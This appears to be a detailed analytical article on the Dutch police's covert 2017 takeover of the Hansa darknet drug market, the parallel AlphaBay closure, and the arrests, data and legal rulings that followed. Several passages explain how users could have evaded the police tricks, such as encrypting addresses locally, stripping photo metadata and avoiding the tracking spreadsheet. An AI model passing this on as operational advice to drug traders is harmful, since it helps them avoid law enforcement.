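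Passwords can also connect an account to an old data leak. The Delft researchers found 185 of the 1,081 vendor passwords in a public collection of leaked ones. A match on a common password means little, because thousands of strangers may use it. But 60 vendors had passwords that appeared fewer than ten times in the collection, so the matching record, with its email address, could easily be the vendor's own. Van de Laarschot notes that police could use this to identify a vendor, but does not report that they did.

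Vendors who used their Hansa password nowhere else lost only their privacy on Hansa. Two-factor login gave further protection against account theft. The site encrypts a short text with the user's public PGP key, and only someone with the private key can read it and finish logging in. About 60% of Hansa's vendors used two-factor login, but only 3% of buyers did. The police could still log a vendor's password, but a vendor who had also turned on two-factor login at Dream could have kept the account there.

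### Messages and delivery addresses

Reason reported that buyers could send a vendor their address unencrypted, tick a box to have the site encrypt it, or encrypt it themselves with PGP software. The box was popular with the many people who find PGP difficult. Hansa's original administrators had warned users that the automatic encryption was not fully secure, according to van de Laarschot.

The police changed the feature so that the site saved a copy of each message before encrypting it. Within a week of the closure, Reason thought the police had found a way to decrypt the messages, and the notice on the site gave a similar impression by listing "PGP-encrypted order information" among the captured data. According to WIRED's later and more detailed account, the police did not need to decrypt the messages because they had the saved copies.

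Suppose that Anna, a buyer in Utrecht, orders five grams of MDMA in early July. She types her name and address into the order form and ticks the box to encrypt them. Hansa's server receives the text over Tor in readable form. A month earlier, the site would have encrypted it with the vendor's public key and kept only the encrypted version, which police could not have read without the vendor's private key. Now the site saves a readable copy for the police before encrypting the message as usual. The vendor decrypts it and posts the drugs, and neither Anna nor the vendor notices anything odd.

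Bram copies the vendor's public key into a program on his own computer, encrypts his address there and pastes the result into the form. The police get a block of characters they cannot read. They still know Bram's username and password, what he bought and when, how much he paid and who sold it to him, but they cannot learn his address from the message.

Bram still has to trust that the key is the vendor's. If he copied it from the vendor's page on Hansa, the police could in principle have put their own key there, read his message and encrypted it again for the vendor. No published account reports that they did this, and a vendor who checked the page would have noticed. Bram could have guarded against it by comparing the key with one the vendor had published elsewhere.

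A buyer also had to trust the vendor to keep his address private. According to *Hansa down, this is cool*, the police added boxes to the site for tracking numbers, shipping addresses and other information, and advised vendors to keep them up to date. If a vendor decrypted a buyer's address and typed it into the box, the police could read it even though the buyer had encrypted it. A special drugs unit used the information to intercept parcels. Haandrikman, of the Dutch police, may have been referring to these boxes when she told Krebs on Security that her team had tried to change users' behaviour by asking for things that helped to identify people and money.

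The police obtained at least 10,000 home addresses, many of them from the altered encryption feature. It is unclear how many buyers protected themselves as Bram did. Only 12% of buyers had a PGP key on their profile, compared with 99.7% of vendors. The buyer figure is a rough guide, because Bram needs the vendor's key to send his address but does not have to publish one himself. Most buyer accounts had also never bought anything, and people who did buy may have been more careful.

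### Photographs

A digital photograph usually contains metadata, which may include the time, the camera model and, if the phone's location services were on, the coordinates where it was taken. Hansa removed this metadata when vendors uploaded photographs of their products. The police changed the feature to save a copy of the original file first, and WIRED reports that they obtained locations from many of the photographs.

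But this worked only for new uploads. Vendors had added most of their photographs before the takeover, and the site had only the cleaned versions of those. The police therefore staged a fault that deleted every photograph on Hansa. According to *Hansa down, this is cool*, they claimed that a hard drive had crashed and asked vendors to send their pictures again.

The staged fault gave the police the coordinates of more than 50 dealers. *Hansa down, this is cool* reports that very few vendors had removed the metadata from their photos, but the police may have found fewer locations because metadata does not always include one. A vendor who had turned off location services would still have revealed the camera model and the time, which might help to confirm a suspect's identity later but would not lead police to a house. Vendors who uploaded a copy saved from Hansa would have revealed nothing,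 since the site had already removed the metadata.

The coordinates also show only where the vendor took the picture. That could be the vendor's home, a rented room or a friend's kitchen, so police still had to find out who used the place. The trick did not affect buyers, who had no products to photograph, and was of little use against vendors of digital goods such as stolen passwords.

### The backup file

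Vendors could download a backup key from Hansa as a "locktime" file. WIRED describes the file as a way to recover bitcoin, while Slashdot describes it as a record of a sale, with the product, buyer, time, price and Hansa's signature. The name supports WIRED's description, because a lock time in bitcoin is a date before which the network will not accept a payment. The file probably held a payment to the vendor that Hansa had signed in advance, perhaps along with details of the sale. It was plain text, so opening it did not connect the vendor's computer to anything.

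The police replaced it with an Excel spreadsheet. They added business information such as turnover and sales rates, which gave vendors another reason to open it. According to iGuRu (2017), a Greek technology site, the spreadsheet contained a hidden image. When a vendor opened the file, their computer contacted a web address unique to that file, and the police could then see which vendor had opened it and from which IP address.

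Tor did not prevent this because the Tor browser protects only its own traffic. Excel is a separate program and normally uses the computer's ordinary internet connection. Once the police had an IP address, they could ask the internet provider which customer had been using it.

This is the best documented of the tricks, because reporters tested the file seven months before the police described it. For *This Is How Cops Trick Dark-Web Criminals Into Unmasking Themselves*, The Daily Beast obtained a copy that seemed to belong to a dealer in the United States. When the reporters opened it in Microsoft Office on Windows, it tried to contact a server in France without using Tor. In July, a Reddit user had found a page identical to Hansa at the server's address. The file's structure resembled a Canarytoken, a tool that companies use to learn when someone opens a stolen document. The Dutch police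 did not respond to The Daily Beast, and Europol declined to comment. Boekelo later confirmed the trick to WIRED and said that 64 sellers had fallen for it.

The file did not expose vendors who never opened it, opened it offline, or sent all of their computer's traffic, not just the browser's, through Tor. If a vendor used a virtual private network (VPN), which relays customers' traffic through its own servers, the police would have seen the VPN's address instead of the vendor's. They could still have approached the VPN company, but it might have kept no records. The Daily Beast's test covered only Microsoft Office on Windows, so the file may also have failed in other programs.

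By late July, Reddit users were warning each other not to open the spreadsheet. Hansa had already closed, but the file could still work on a vendor's computer. iGuRu suggested that some vendors might open saved copies only after the closure, hoping to recover money from the market. Boekelo did not say whether the 64 included anyone who had done so.

### Multisig payments

The police also disabled multisig. This allowed them to seize users' money but did not identify anyone. Published accounts do not explain Hansa's payment system in detail, but in the common two-of-three arrangement, the buyer, seller and market each hold a key and two keys are needed to move funds, so the police could not have taken the money with the market's key alone.

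Suppose Anna's MDMA costs 0.02 bitcoin, about $50 at the time. Before the change, Anna sends the money to a payment address that the site creates from three keys, one each for Anna, the vendor and Hansa. If police seize the server while the parcel is in the post, they get only Hansa's key. They need a second signature to move the money, and neither Anna nor the vendor is likely to provide it.

After the change, Anna sends her 0.02 bitcoin to an address that only the police control. If the parcel arrives, they can release the money to the vendor, which they must do often enough to keep the market credible. If they close Hansa while the parcel is in the post, they can keep the money without anyone else's signature. Anna could discover the change by checking whether the payment address includes her key, but most people would leave that to the site.

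Sources disagree on how many bitcoins the police seized. In July 2017, The Next Web reported over 1,000, worth more than $2 million, and WIRED later reported 1,200. *Hansa down, this is cool* gives over 2,500. The lower figures are more plausible. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg's estimates imply that the average Hansa order before the takeover was worth about $100, so the roughly 27,000 orders under police control would have totaled about $2.7 million. At July 2017 prices, 1,200 bitcoins were worth about the same.

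Even that amount is surprisingly high, because the police could not have kept a whole month's sales while paying vendors normally. The seized money must therefore have included other money besides payments for parcels in the post, such as balances users had left on the site or deposits vendors paid to trade there. A total of 2,500 bitcoins would be even harder to explain unless it included money from elsewhere in the investigation.

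Disabling multisig would not have given the police control of payments that users had already locked under the old system. Vendors who withdrew their earnings quickly also had less to lose. Those who left money on Hansa were relying on a protection that no longer existed, and a backup file would not have recovered any money from sales made after the change.

### Why the protections failed, and for how many

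The police could do all this without breaking Tor, PGP or bitcoin because Hansa's users relied on the site to hash their passwords, encrypt their messages, remove metadata from their photographs, supply a safe backup file and set up their payments. The police controlled the code and could change it without changing how the pages looked, so users could not see whether the server was still doing these things properly.

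Users were much safer if they protected their information on their own computers. Bram encrypted his address before sending it, and a vendor could remove the location from a photograph before uploading it. Passwords were a partial exception because users had to send them to Hansa to log in, and could only limit the damage by using a different one on every site. The spreadsheet was another exception because the vendor's own computer made the connection that revealed the IP address, but vendors opened the file because they trusted Hansa to supply a harmless one.

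The tricks used to locate vendors worked on only a small share of them. The table uses the Delft researchers' count of 1,733 vendors, which excludes anyone who joined after 20 June, and WIRED's figure of 3,600 at the market's peak.

| Change | Vendors caught | Share of 1,733 | Share of 3,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable passwords | 1,081 | 62% | At least 30% |
| Staged loss of photographs | More than 50 | About 3% | About 1.4% |
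| Excel file | 64 | 3.7% | 1.8% |

The password figure is much larger because vendors only had to log in for the police to capture their passwords, but a password alone did not show who or where a vendor was. The password figure's share of the higher total is a minimum, since the police also logged the passwords of vendors who arrived from AlphaBay, and the researchers did not count these. The photograph trick and the Excel file together located at most about 114 vendors, between 3% and 7% of the total, and fewer if any vendor fell for both. Some of the rest may have been careful, while others may have ignored the requests.

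The police had far more success with buyers than with vendors. If the 10,000 or more home addresses all came from the month under police control, at least one order in three revealed an address. Nearly every vendor had a PGP key and some experience using it, whereas most buyers had not published one and many relied on Hansa to do the encryption.

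## The AlphaBay closure and the arrival of its users

The Dutch police first discussed taking over Hansa in the autumn of 2016, before they knew that American investigators were getting close to AlphaBay. They found out in the spring of 2017. The FBI had located an AlphaBay server in the Netherlands and discreetly told the Dutch police that it might need their help to monitor and later seize it, according to *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 3*. The news spread through the police offices in Driebergen to the Hansa team. WIRED dates the FBI's approach to shortly after the team traced Hansa to Lithuania, so it probably came in April or May.

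### Why the police took Hansa first

The Americans wanted to close AlphaBay and convict its administrator, Alexandre Cazes. They hoped to seize his servers and his unlocked laptop when they arrested him. These plans did not depend on Hansa, but the Dutch stood to gain because AlphaBay's closure would send many people looking for a new market. Petra Haandrikman, the Dutch team leader, told KrebsOnSecurity how her team had reacted: "What's better than if they come to us?"

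Europol hosted a meeting where 12 agencies agreed on a strategy for the operations against AlphaBay and Hansa. In early July it also ran a command post where staff from the FBI, the DEA and the US Justice Department worked with its own cybercrime specialists. In its release, reproduced by Dissent, Europol credits the FBI, the DEA, the Dutch police and itself with developing the strategy together. That may be fair about the timing, but the Dutch had thought of the takeover before AlphaBay was involved.

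The Dutch police had full control of Hansa by about 23 June, which gave them 12 days to run it before AlphaBay's users arrived. If the FBI had closed AlphaBay first, those users would have moved to a Hansa still run by its two real administrators. The administrators had already moved their servers once, apparently because they suspected something, and might have done so again after the largest market closed. The Dutch would also have had to copy a database that was growing much faster. Closing both markets on the same day would have been simpler, but many users would then probably have gone to Dream Market, which the police did not control.

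It is unclear whether the Americans waited for the Dutch. US prosecutors charged Cazes on 1 June, five weeks before his arrest, but preparing a raid in Thailand could have taken that long anyway.

The plan also required the FBI to keep quiet. Haandrikman said the FBI wanted AlphaBay's closure to look like an exit scam, so that users would move to another market and then discover that the police controlled that one too, which would hit the markets harder. An announcement might have spoiled this by making users wonder what else the police had, whereas users who thought an administrator had robbed them would look for a more honest market. Haandrikman was describing another agency's intentions, and neither the Europol nor the American release mentions an exit scam, but the FBI's two weeks of silence fit her account.

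### The arrest in Bangkok

On the morning of 5 July, undercover Thai officers surrounded Cazes's house at the end of a quiet street in western Bangkok. One was trimming plants, another was working on a wiring box, and a third was viewing the house next door with an American DEA agent who posed as her husband. The team had intended to draw Cazes out with a parcel, but dropped the plan the day before, when the local post office warned them that he never signed for deliveries himself. *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 5* describes the rest of the operation in detail.

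A DEA agent at police headquarters checked a web forum that Cazes used and saw that he was online, so he was probably at his computer. Then AlphaBay's server in Lithuania crashed, so the team had to act at once. A Thai officer reversed a Toyota into Cazes's front gate and loudly insisted on paying for the damage. Cazes came down to look. While several officers held him in the street, another ran upstairs and found his laptop open and logged in to AlphaBay as administrator.

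The laptop held the keys to Cazes's cryptocurrency wallets and a list of his assets, which he valued at more than $23 million. FBI analysts began moving the coins into FBI wallets. The indictment contained 16 counts, including racketeering, drug distribution, identity theft and money laundering. The prosecutors hoped that Cazes would agree to extradition and perhaps become an informant, so the Thai police kept him in an office at their headquarters and let him order his meals. He died in custody on 12 July, apparently by suicide.

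The Americans had their own reason for secrecy. They hoped to turn Cazes into an informant, and his contacts would have been unlikely to confide in him if they had known about the arrest. It was hard to keep secret because his wife and her father saw him in handcuffs, two visitors from Quebec were asleep in the house, and an estate agent was showing the property next door. But AlphaBay's users did not know who ran the market, so gossip about a Canadian in Bangkok would have meant little to them.

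### What AlphaBay's users believed

Security Affairs' *AlphaBay Market, one of the largest Dark Web marketplaces is down* reported that the site had gone offline without explanation on Tuesday night, 4 July in American time. According to Hackread, the FBI later put the same date on its seizure notice.

Users on Reddit and Twitter soon accused the administrators of an exit scam, and Security Affairs pointed to large withdrawals of bitcoin. The FBI may have made some of these withdrawals. Anyone watching the public ledger could see coins leaving AlphaBay's addresses, but not whether a thief or the police had moved them.

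The best evidence of what users thought comes from *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches on Dark Net*, Bradley and Stringhini's study of two Reddit forums, one of them British, about darknet markets. They searched for mentions of AlphaBay and Hansa from 1 July to 12 July, the day before news of Cazes's arrest reached the forums, and found 708 posts and 2,716 comments. They discarded 43% of the comments as irrelevant and sorted the rest by theme.

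About a quarter of the discussion was speculation about the closure. Nearly half of these comments blamed an exit scam. A police operation was the second most popular theory, followed by maintenance or an attack on the site. People who doubted police involvement pointed out that no agency had announced anything, so the FBI's silence was having the intended effect. Others doubted the exit scam because AlphaBay had not blocked withdrawals in the days before it vanished. Slightly more comments described the closure as temporary than as permanent, though fewer called it temporary as the days passed.

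Suspicion of the police did not stop people from moving to another market. Some users worried that the police now had their data, and others advised them to change their passwords or, in a few cases, to find a lawyer. But of the 132 comments about whether to keep trading, only two came from users who said they were leaving for good and seven from users who said they were taking a break. In the rest, users discussed where to go next. The exit-scam story may therefore have mattered less than Haandrikman thought. The police needed users to trust Hansa, and even people who guessed that the police had closed AlphaBay had little reason to connect the closure with Hansa.

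Users recommended Hansa more often than any other market, and only three comments expressed a clear dislike of it. Dream, the next most recommended, attracted almost as many negative comments as positive ones. People who recommended Hansa mainly said that multisig made it safer, which would have appealed to users who had lost money on AlphaBay. In at least 164 comments, people described how AlphaBay's closure had affected them, and the most common complaint was that they had lost money held in escrow. Some claimed to have lost tens of thousands, without naming the currency.

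A moderator of AlphaBay's Reddit forum gave the same reassurance, writing that the "money is never kept by Hansa". Benjamin Vitaris, who quoted him in Bitcoin Magazine about a week after the closure, added that Hansa had also ended "finalizing early", in which buyers pay a vendor directly before the goods arrive. This practice had led to many scams. But the Dutch police disabled multisig at some point during their month in charge, so AlphaBay's users were choosing Hansa for a protection that the police had removed or were about to remove.

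Bradley and Stringhini could not check whether the forum commenters used the markets or had lost money, and people with losses were probably more likely to post. Someone who gave up buying drugs online in July 2017 may have stopped reading the forum, so two departures in 132 comments is probably an underestimate. The commenters' preference for Hansa is more reliable because it matches the registration figures.

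### More than 5,000 registrations a day

The NHTCU told WIRED that more than 5,000 people a day registered on Hansa at the height of the influx, eight times the normal rate. Europol's release also describes an eight-fold increase in new members.

At the Washington press conference on 20 July, Europol's director, Rob Wainwright, announced an eight-fold increase in "human users", according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017). A WIRED report from the same day, copied to the Interesting People mailing list, quotes him as saying "new users". That wording agrees with Europol's release and makes more sense. The police ended up with data on 420,000 users, and if total membership had grown eight-fold to reach that number, Hansa would have needed almost 25,000 registrations a day between 5 and 20 July.

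The 5,000 were mostly buyers. The figure cannot be a count of new vendors, because even the highest published estimate of Hansa's vendors is only 3,600 in total.

Other markets also competed for these customers. On 9 July, RS Club Market offered its members 30% of its commission on the people they brought in, according to SecurityBrief UK, and House of Lions offered to negotiate its fee with AlphaBay vendors who could prove their record. Hansa soon had too many new customers. The Sociable cites an estimate that AlphaBay took in $600,000 to $800,000 a day, while Hansa's roughly 1,000 daily orders, at about $100 each, came to around $100,000. If a quarter of AlphaBay's trade had moved to Hansa, the police would have had to handle more than twice as many sales.

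### The registration freeze

According to WIRED, the police had to record about 1,000 orders a day and report them to Europol, and the paperwork became unmanageable. They could not refuse orders without annoying customers, so they stopped accepting new users.

The notice they put on the site gave a different reason: "Due to the influx of Alphabay refugees we are dealing with technical issues." Haandrikman later said that the technical side had not been the problem, but the excuse was believable because users had been having trouble reaching Hansa that week. SecurityBrief UK suggested that the extra traffic might be responsible, since people could look at Hansa's products without logging in. The notice may have been partly true, even if the orders were the main concern.

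Vitaris reported the registration freeze about a week after AlphaBay disappeared, which suggests that it began between about 10 and 12 July. WIRED says that it lasted ten days and began after 13 July, when the press revealed that police had closed AlphaBay. But a ten-day freeze starting then would have run past 20 July, when Hansa closed, and Haandrikman said that her team had reopened registration before the closure. With the earlier start, the freeze would have lasted ten days at most, and Haandrikman's "a few days" may be closer. The earlier start also means that many of the newcomers joined while an exit scam was still the leading explanation for AlphaBay's closure.

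While registration was closed, some Hansa users sold their accounts on Reddit. Haandrikman had read of one that sold for $40 about five minutes before the police reopened registration. The sale could have caused trouble for investigators, because one username now covered the purchases of two people.

The freeze sent some of AlphaBay's users elsewhere. The forum moderator who had praised Hansa now recommended Dream as "the only decent market for new users". The police had timed the takeover to catch people leaving AlphaBay, but they did not have enough staff to handle everyone who came. Users who had already registered could still order, and the police could still watch them.

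### The end of the operation

On 13 July, the Wall Street Journal reported that police in several countries were behind AlphaBay's closure, according to Inverse. The story that AlphaBay had closed in an exit scam had lasted eight days. The report did not expose the operation on Hansa, which continued for another week. Users discussing Hansa on Reddit did not predict its closure.

The workload, the only reason WIRED gives for ending the operation, does not explain the choice of 20 July. The date probably had more to do with the Americans, who had little left to hide about AlphaBay after the newspaper report. On 19 July, US prosecutors filed a claim to the worldwide assets of Cazes and his wife, and the next day the US Justice Department held its press conference in Washington with Europol's director. The Dutch also had to reveal the takeover at some point if they wanted to damage trust in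 the markets. By announcing both actions together, the authorities told AlphaBay's former users that the police had closed AlphaBay and had been running Hansa, the market they fled to.

Visitors to Hansa on 20 July found a seizure notice in place of the market. It linked to a Tor site where the NHTCU listed drug buyers and vendors whom police had identified or arrested. The unit wrote that police traced people who offered illegal goods on darknet markets, and continued: "Are you one of them? Then you have our attention."

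## What the collected data led to

In March 2018, eight months after closing Hansa, Dutch police told WIRED that they held at least some data on 420,000 users. By then they had arrested a dozen vendors. The published figures count different things, so a smaller figure is not necessarily part of a larger one.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 420,000 | Users on whom the police had at least some data | WIRED |
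| About 10,000 | Foreign buyers' addresses that the police gave to Europol | *Dutch Police ran dark web drug marketplace for 27 days* |
| More than 500 | Dutch delivery addresses that the police gave to couriers and postal services | *Dutch Police ran dark web drug marketplace for 27 days* |
| About 50 | Police visits to buyers' homes by March 2018 | WIRED |
| 12 | Top vendors arrested by March 2018 | WIRED |
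| 1 | High-volume buyer arrested by March 2018 | WIRED |

All six figures come from the police. The Delft researchers' work on the seized database indirectly supports the first. They found readable passwords for 85,620 ordinary members, about a fifth of the total, which implies a little over 420,000 accounts. The police figure therefore seems to cover everyone who had ever registered, including people who never bought anything. About four in five did not log in while the police ran the site, so for many of them "some data" may mean little more than a nickname and a hashed password.

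The police release describes the 10,000 addresses as foreign, so the 500 Dutch addresses are counted separately. About 95% of the roughly 10,500 total were outside the Netherlands.

### What an ordinary seizure would have produced

If the Dutch police had closed Hansa on 20 June, the day of the administrators' arrest, and kept the servers, they would still have had a great deal of data. The disks they copied in 2016 already held every sale in the market's history and every conversation in its message system, and a seizure in June would have brought those records up to date. Most messages were encrypted, but the police could have read the address of any buyer who had sent it in plain text. They have not published how many addresses they could have found this way.

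During the weeks of covert control, the Dutch police obtained readable passwords and the locations or network addresses of up to 114 vendors. They also obtained records of the people who arrived from AlphaBay after 5 July, who would not have been on Hansa's disks. Most of the home addresses probably came from these weeks too, since the police release mentions them directly after the "tens of thousands" of unencrypted messages about orders that officers had intercepted "in the past weeks".

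These addresses were also more useful than old ones. If a buyer entered an address on 10 July, the police could ask a courier to stop the parcel. With an address from a 2016 order, they would only have known where someone may once have received drugs.

### The seized bitcoin

According to the police release, police seized more than 1,000 bitcoins, then worth about two million euros, and transferred them to the Public Prosecution Service. WIRED gives 1,200 bitcoins worth about $12 million. Most of the difference in value comes from the price of bitcoin, which rose from around €2,000 in July 2017 to about $10,000 the following March. The amount the Dutch state received depended on when it sold the coins, and neither source gives that date.

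It is also unclear who owned the bitcoins. The release mentions them immediately after the arrest of a top Hansa seller but does not identify the account owners. If some of the coins belonged to that seller, this would help explain why the total was higher than expected from a month of escrow payments. WIRED, however, attributes the whole amount to Hansa and to the disabling of multisig. If that is correct, an ordinary seizure of the servers would have yielded none of it.

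### Arrests and convictions of vendors

The seller mentioned in the release was arrested in Krimpen aan den IJssel, a town near Rotterdam, in the week police closed Hansa. NL Times' *Dutch police takes down international dark web market* (2017) reported that at least four dealers had been arrested in the Netherlands by then. Gert Ras, the head of the NHTCU, told WIRED in March 2018 that police had arrested a dozen top vendors and that more arrests would follow within weeks.

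A dozen is less than 1% of Hansa's vendors by any published total. It is about a tenth of the 114 or so vendors whom the photograph and spreadsheet tricks may have located, but some of those 114 presumably lived outside the Netherlands. Police may also have found some of the dozen by other means.

*Hansa down, this is cool*, which covers the officers' conference talk that same week, reports that "hundreds of arrests followed". It does not break the number down by country or separate vendors from buyers, so the number is weaker evidence than Ras's figure of a dozen. It might include arrests that other police forces made with the Dutch data.

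Some cases took much longer. In May 2018, Dutch police arrested a 28-year-old Rotterdam man on suspicion of selling hacked PayPal accounts on Hansa, Dream Market and elsewhere. Police had learned of him through the Hansa operation, according to NL Times' *Rotterdam man caught selling hacked PayPal accounts* (2018). The case is unusual because he allegedly sold data rather than drugs, so there were no parcels for police to intercept.

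In July 2019, the Rotterdam District Court sentenced a Hansa vendor to five years in prison, the heaviest documented sentence. Oerlemans and van Wegberg report that he had laundered more than €800,000 in bitcoin and, with others, delivered over 22,000 drug orders. The group hid drugs in 3D-printed packaging that looked like make-up boxes, among other things. The court also convicted two co-defendants. The vendor may be the seller from the police release, since Krimpen aan den IJssel is near Rotterdam, but Oerlemans and van Wegberg do not make that connection.

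Police could hardly have gathered all the evidence in that case during the weeks they controlled Hansa. The whole market handled about 27,000 orders in that time, and one vendor would not have accounted for four-fifths of them. The count of 22,000 must have come largely from older records, either on Hansa's disks or in the vendor's own files. For a large vendor, the sales history showed how much an account had sold, and the covert operation could help police find its owner. Officers also made several test purchases on Hansa, which could connect an online account to a physical parcel.

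### Parcels and home visits

Police first used Dutch buyers' addresses to stop deliveries. The Next Web reported that on the day Hansa closed, the police wrote on Twitter that they had intercepted parcels with the help of postal and courier companies. DutchNews.nl later reported that hundreds had been intercepted. If there was one parcel for each of the roughly 500 addresses, the Dutch police could have stopped about 2% of the orders placed during the takeover. Police elsewhere may have stopped others, since the Dutch also shared shipping information through Europol.

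Wilbert Paulissen, the Dutch police's head of detectives, said in July 2017 that the police were interested in the 500 Dutch buyers. He said the operation was meant to catch as many offenders as possible and to make it clear that people should not buy drugs online. Police could pursue the second aim without a prosecution by making "knock-and-talk" visits, in which officers go to buyers' homes and tell them that the police know about their purchases.

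By March 2018, the Dutch police had made about 50 such visits and arrested only the one high-volume buyer. If all the visits were to the 500 Dutch buyers, about one in ten of them received one. "We have the data. It's here, and it's not going away," Ras told WIRED. Buyers who had not heard from the police could still worry about a visit, even if the NHTCU did little more.

Some of the visits were part of an international day of action that the DEA and the Dutch police announced in The Hague on 15 February 2018. The American part was called Operation Decrypt and the Dutch part Operation Mirum. Officers in both countries used Hansa's purchase records to visit people they suspected of buying opioids. In the United States, DEA agents also handed out leaflets in nearby neighbourhoods and talked to residents about opioids and the dark web. The FBI, the customs and tax authorities and the postal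 inspectors helped.

The DEA described the visits as "numerous" but gave no figure for them or for arrests. Besides warning buyers, the visits gave officers information that, according to the announcement, could lead to search warrants, arrests and seizures. A frightened buyer might, for example, hand over a vendor's packaging or explain how a parcel had arrived. The Americans focused on opioid buyers and presented the action as part of their response to the opioid crisis, in which even a small purchase could kill the buyer.

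### Reused passwords on Dream Market

Officers could also try the Hansa passwords on other markets, where they would work for vendors who had reused them and had not turned on two-factor login. Anyone who got into a Dream Market account this way could lock the vendor out and replace the PGP key on the profile. The intruder could then read any address that a new buyer encrypted with that key.

Within a week of Hansa's closure, Dream's users had counted 14 accounts with altered keys, and iGuRu published the vendors' names. A few days later, CyberTalk (2017), a less detailed source, reported at least 16. Slashdot's *Crooks reused passwords on the dark web* repeated reports that police were using the accounts to set traps or map sales.

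The replacement key signed "Dutch Police" is weak evidence of police involvement by itself, since anyone can put any name on a PGP key, and police trying to trap buyers would have had good reason not to use their own. The timing is more persuasive. One vendor quoted by Sophos wrote that his details had changed on the night Hansa went offline. The police were also the most likely to have a large set of readable Hansa passwords.

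Ronnie Tokazowski, an analyst at the security company Flashpoint, told Krebs on Security that the Dutch police and the FBI had mentioned using passwords from AlphaBay and Hansa to get into vendors' accounts on other markets. His account is second-hand, but he gave it on 20 July, before the press reported the lost accounts. The Dutch prosecutor Martijn Egberts confirmed that the authorities would keep the passwords but said, "how we use it exactly we will keep to ourselves for now."

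The police therefore probably took over accounts on Dream, but the known number is small. Even 16 accounts would be only about 1.5% of the 1,081 Hansa vendors whose passwords the police had logged. Many of the other vendors may have used a different password or two-factor login on Dream, or had no account there. The police could also have entered accounts without changing anything, and the owners might never have noticed. None of the reports connects an arrest to one of these accounts.

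### The two administrators

Hansa's administrators, the men from Siegen and Cologne, went into pre-trial detention immediately after their arrest on 20 June 2017. They were still detained a month later and, according to the Dutch police release, could have contact only with their lawyers. They faced accusations over both Hansa and the e-book site LuL.to.

No reliable record of a trial, verdict or sentence has turned up for either man in the drug case or the e-book case. A March 2018 WIRED article describes them as charged and implies that they had not yet gone on trial. The International Publishers Association's *IPA welcomes German takedown of online pirated book vendor* reports three arrests over LuL.to and a continuing investigation, but no outcome.

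The prosecutions may still have succeeded. Without published names, outsiders would find it hard to match a German court report to these defendants. The two cases had also begun with different prosecutors, in Frankfurt and Bamberg, and might have ended separately. But the public record has more on the sentence of one Hansa vendor than on what happened to the men who owned the site.

### Why so few records became cases

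The police have not fully explained why only a dozen vendors were arrested when Hansa had 420,000 users, but the figures suggest several reasons. The most basic is that an account record does not identify a person. The police had about 10,500 buyers' addresses, one for every 40 accounts, and even an address could be shared, out of date or under a false name. To convict someone, investigators would normally need more evidence, such as the parcel, a payment they could trace to the suspect, or a phone with the Hansa account on it.

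Most of the addresses were also outside Dutch jurisdiction, so the Dutch police gave the information to Europol, which passed it on to national forces. Each force then had to decide whether to spend time investigating someone who had bought a few grams of MDMA on a foreign website. Ras promised the data to any police force that wanted it, but he could not make anyone open a case. A force that did open one might need further evidence from the Dutch through formal legal assistance. Oerlemans and van Wegberg cite Europol's 2019 complaint that this system was inadequate for digital investigations within the EU.

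The size of the purchases also mattered. An average Hansa order was worth about $100, and investigating one could take as much work as investigating a much larger sale, so pursuing someone who had bought cannabis once was a poor use of police time. The police choices fit this explanation. The Dutch arrested top vendors and one high-volume buyer, while the February action concentrated on opioids.

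Delay further weakened the small cases. By the February visits, even the newest Hansa order was almost seven months old, and the buyer had probably used the drugs. But large vendors tended to keep trading, so police could still find stock, money or packaging long after the market had closed.

The NHTCU had also struggled with the paperwork for 1,000 orders a day while running Hansa. It could not have investigated all the buyers behind those orders, let alone everyone in the older records. Sending addresses to couriers and visiting a few dozen homes took far less work than hundreds of prosecutions. Oerlemans and van Wegberg point out that the operation aimed to disrupt the trade as well as gather evidence, and that most people affected by such disruption never appear before a judge.

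## Whether the operation was lawful

While running Hansa, Dutch officers did things that are normally crimes. They provided a place to sell drugs, held buyers' money and decided who got it when a deal went wrong. TNO, a Dutch research institute, noted in 2017 that the courts would have to decide whether this was lawful. Courts can rule on this only when prosecutors bring a user to trial, and few of Hansa's users have been tried.

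The Rotterdam District Court gave the main ruling on 3 July 2019, when it sentenced a Hansa vendor to five years in prison. The court accepted that the police had the legal power to take over the market, and it found no entrapment. But the defence never objected that the police had let drugs reach buyers, and the published commentary reports no decision on most of the technical tricks the police used.

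### The power to infiltrate

Dutch rules on undercover work grew out of a scandal in the 1990s. A police team let thousands of kilos of cocaine into the country to watch the smuggling routes, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). A parliamentary inquiry criticised the team for helping organised crime and acting without the justice ministry's knowledge. The inquiry led to the Special Investigative Powers Act, which took effect on 1 February 2000, according to an instruction to prosecutors in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2014). The act added rules on undercover methods to the Code of Criminal Procedure.

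Article 126h of the Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure, which covers infiltration, allows a prosecutor to order an officer to join or assist a group of people reasonably suspected of planning or committing crimes. The offence under investigation must be serious, and the investigation must urgently require infiltration. The written order must describe the group, how officers will work and any offences they can expect to commit. Officers may then commit those offences, because the group would soon notice a member who never broke the law.

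According to Oerlemans and van Wegberg, the Rotterdam court held that this power covered the police when they took over the technical infrastructure, acted as administrator, responded to buyers' requests, exchanged messages, kept up contacts and made test purchases. Lawmakers had said as early as 1999 that police could infiltrate online under the same conditions as offline, so the power applied even though Hansa was a website.

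The court gave few reasons, and Oerlemans and van Wegberg complain that it did not make clear on what basis, and under what conditions, the police had taken over the administrators' accounts. Jan-Jaap Oerlemans, a specialist in cybercrime law at Leiden University, had argued earlier that police may use a suspect's account under a lesser power, the systematic gathering of information, if the suspect shares the login details voluntarily. Once officers commit an offence through the account, they need the infiltration power. This reasoning seems to fit Hansa, where both administrators handed over their login details after their arrest and officers then used them to run a drug market. A lawyer might ask how voluntary such help is from someone in a police cell, but the administrators would be better placed to raise this than a vendor.

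### Whether the police took part in each sale

An infiltrator usually joins a group that someone else leads, but on Hansa, officers replaced the leaders and ran the market themselves. If a buyer ordered MDMA in July 2017, the police displayed the vendor's advertisement, passed on the order, held the buyer's bitcoin and released it to the vendor when the parcel arrived. Prosecutors in Frankfurt accused the two original administrators of abetting drug sales by doing the same work.

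The police helped with every sale, so it is hard to argue that they merely watched. The infiltration order made this lawful, provided that it covered running the market, and the Rotterdam court accepted that it did. This is a reasonable reading of Article 126h, which sets no limit on how senior an infiltrator may become. There was also still a group to infiltrate after the arrests, because the moderators and vendors carried on.

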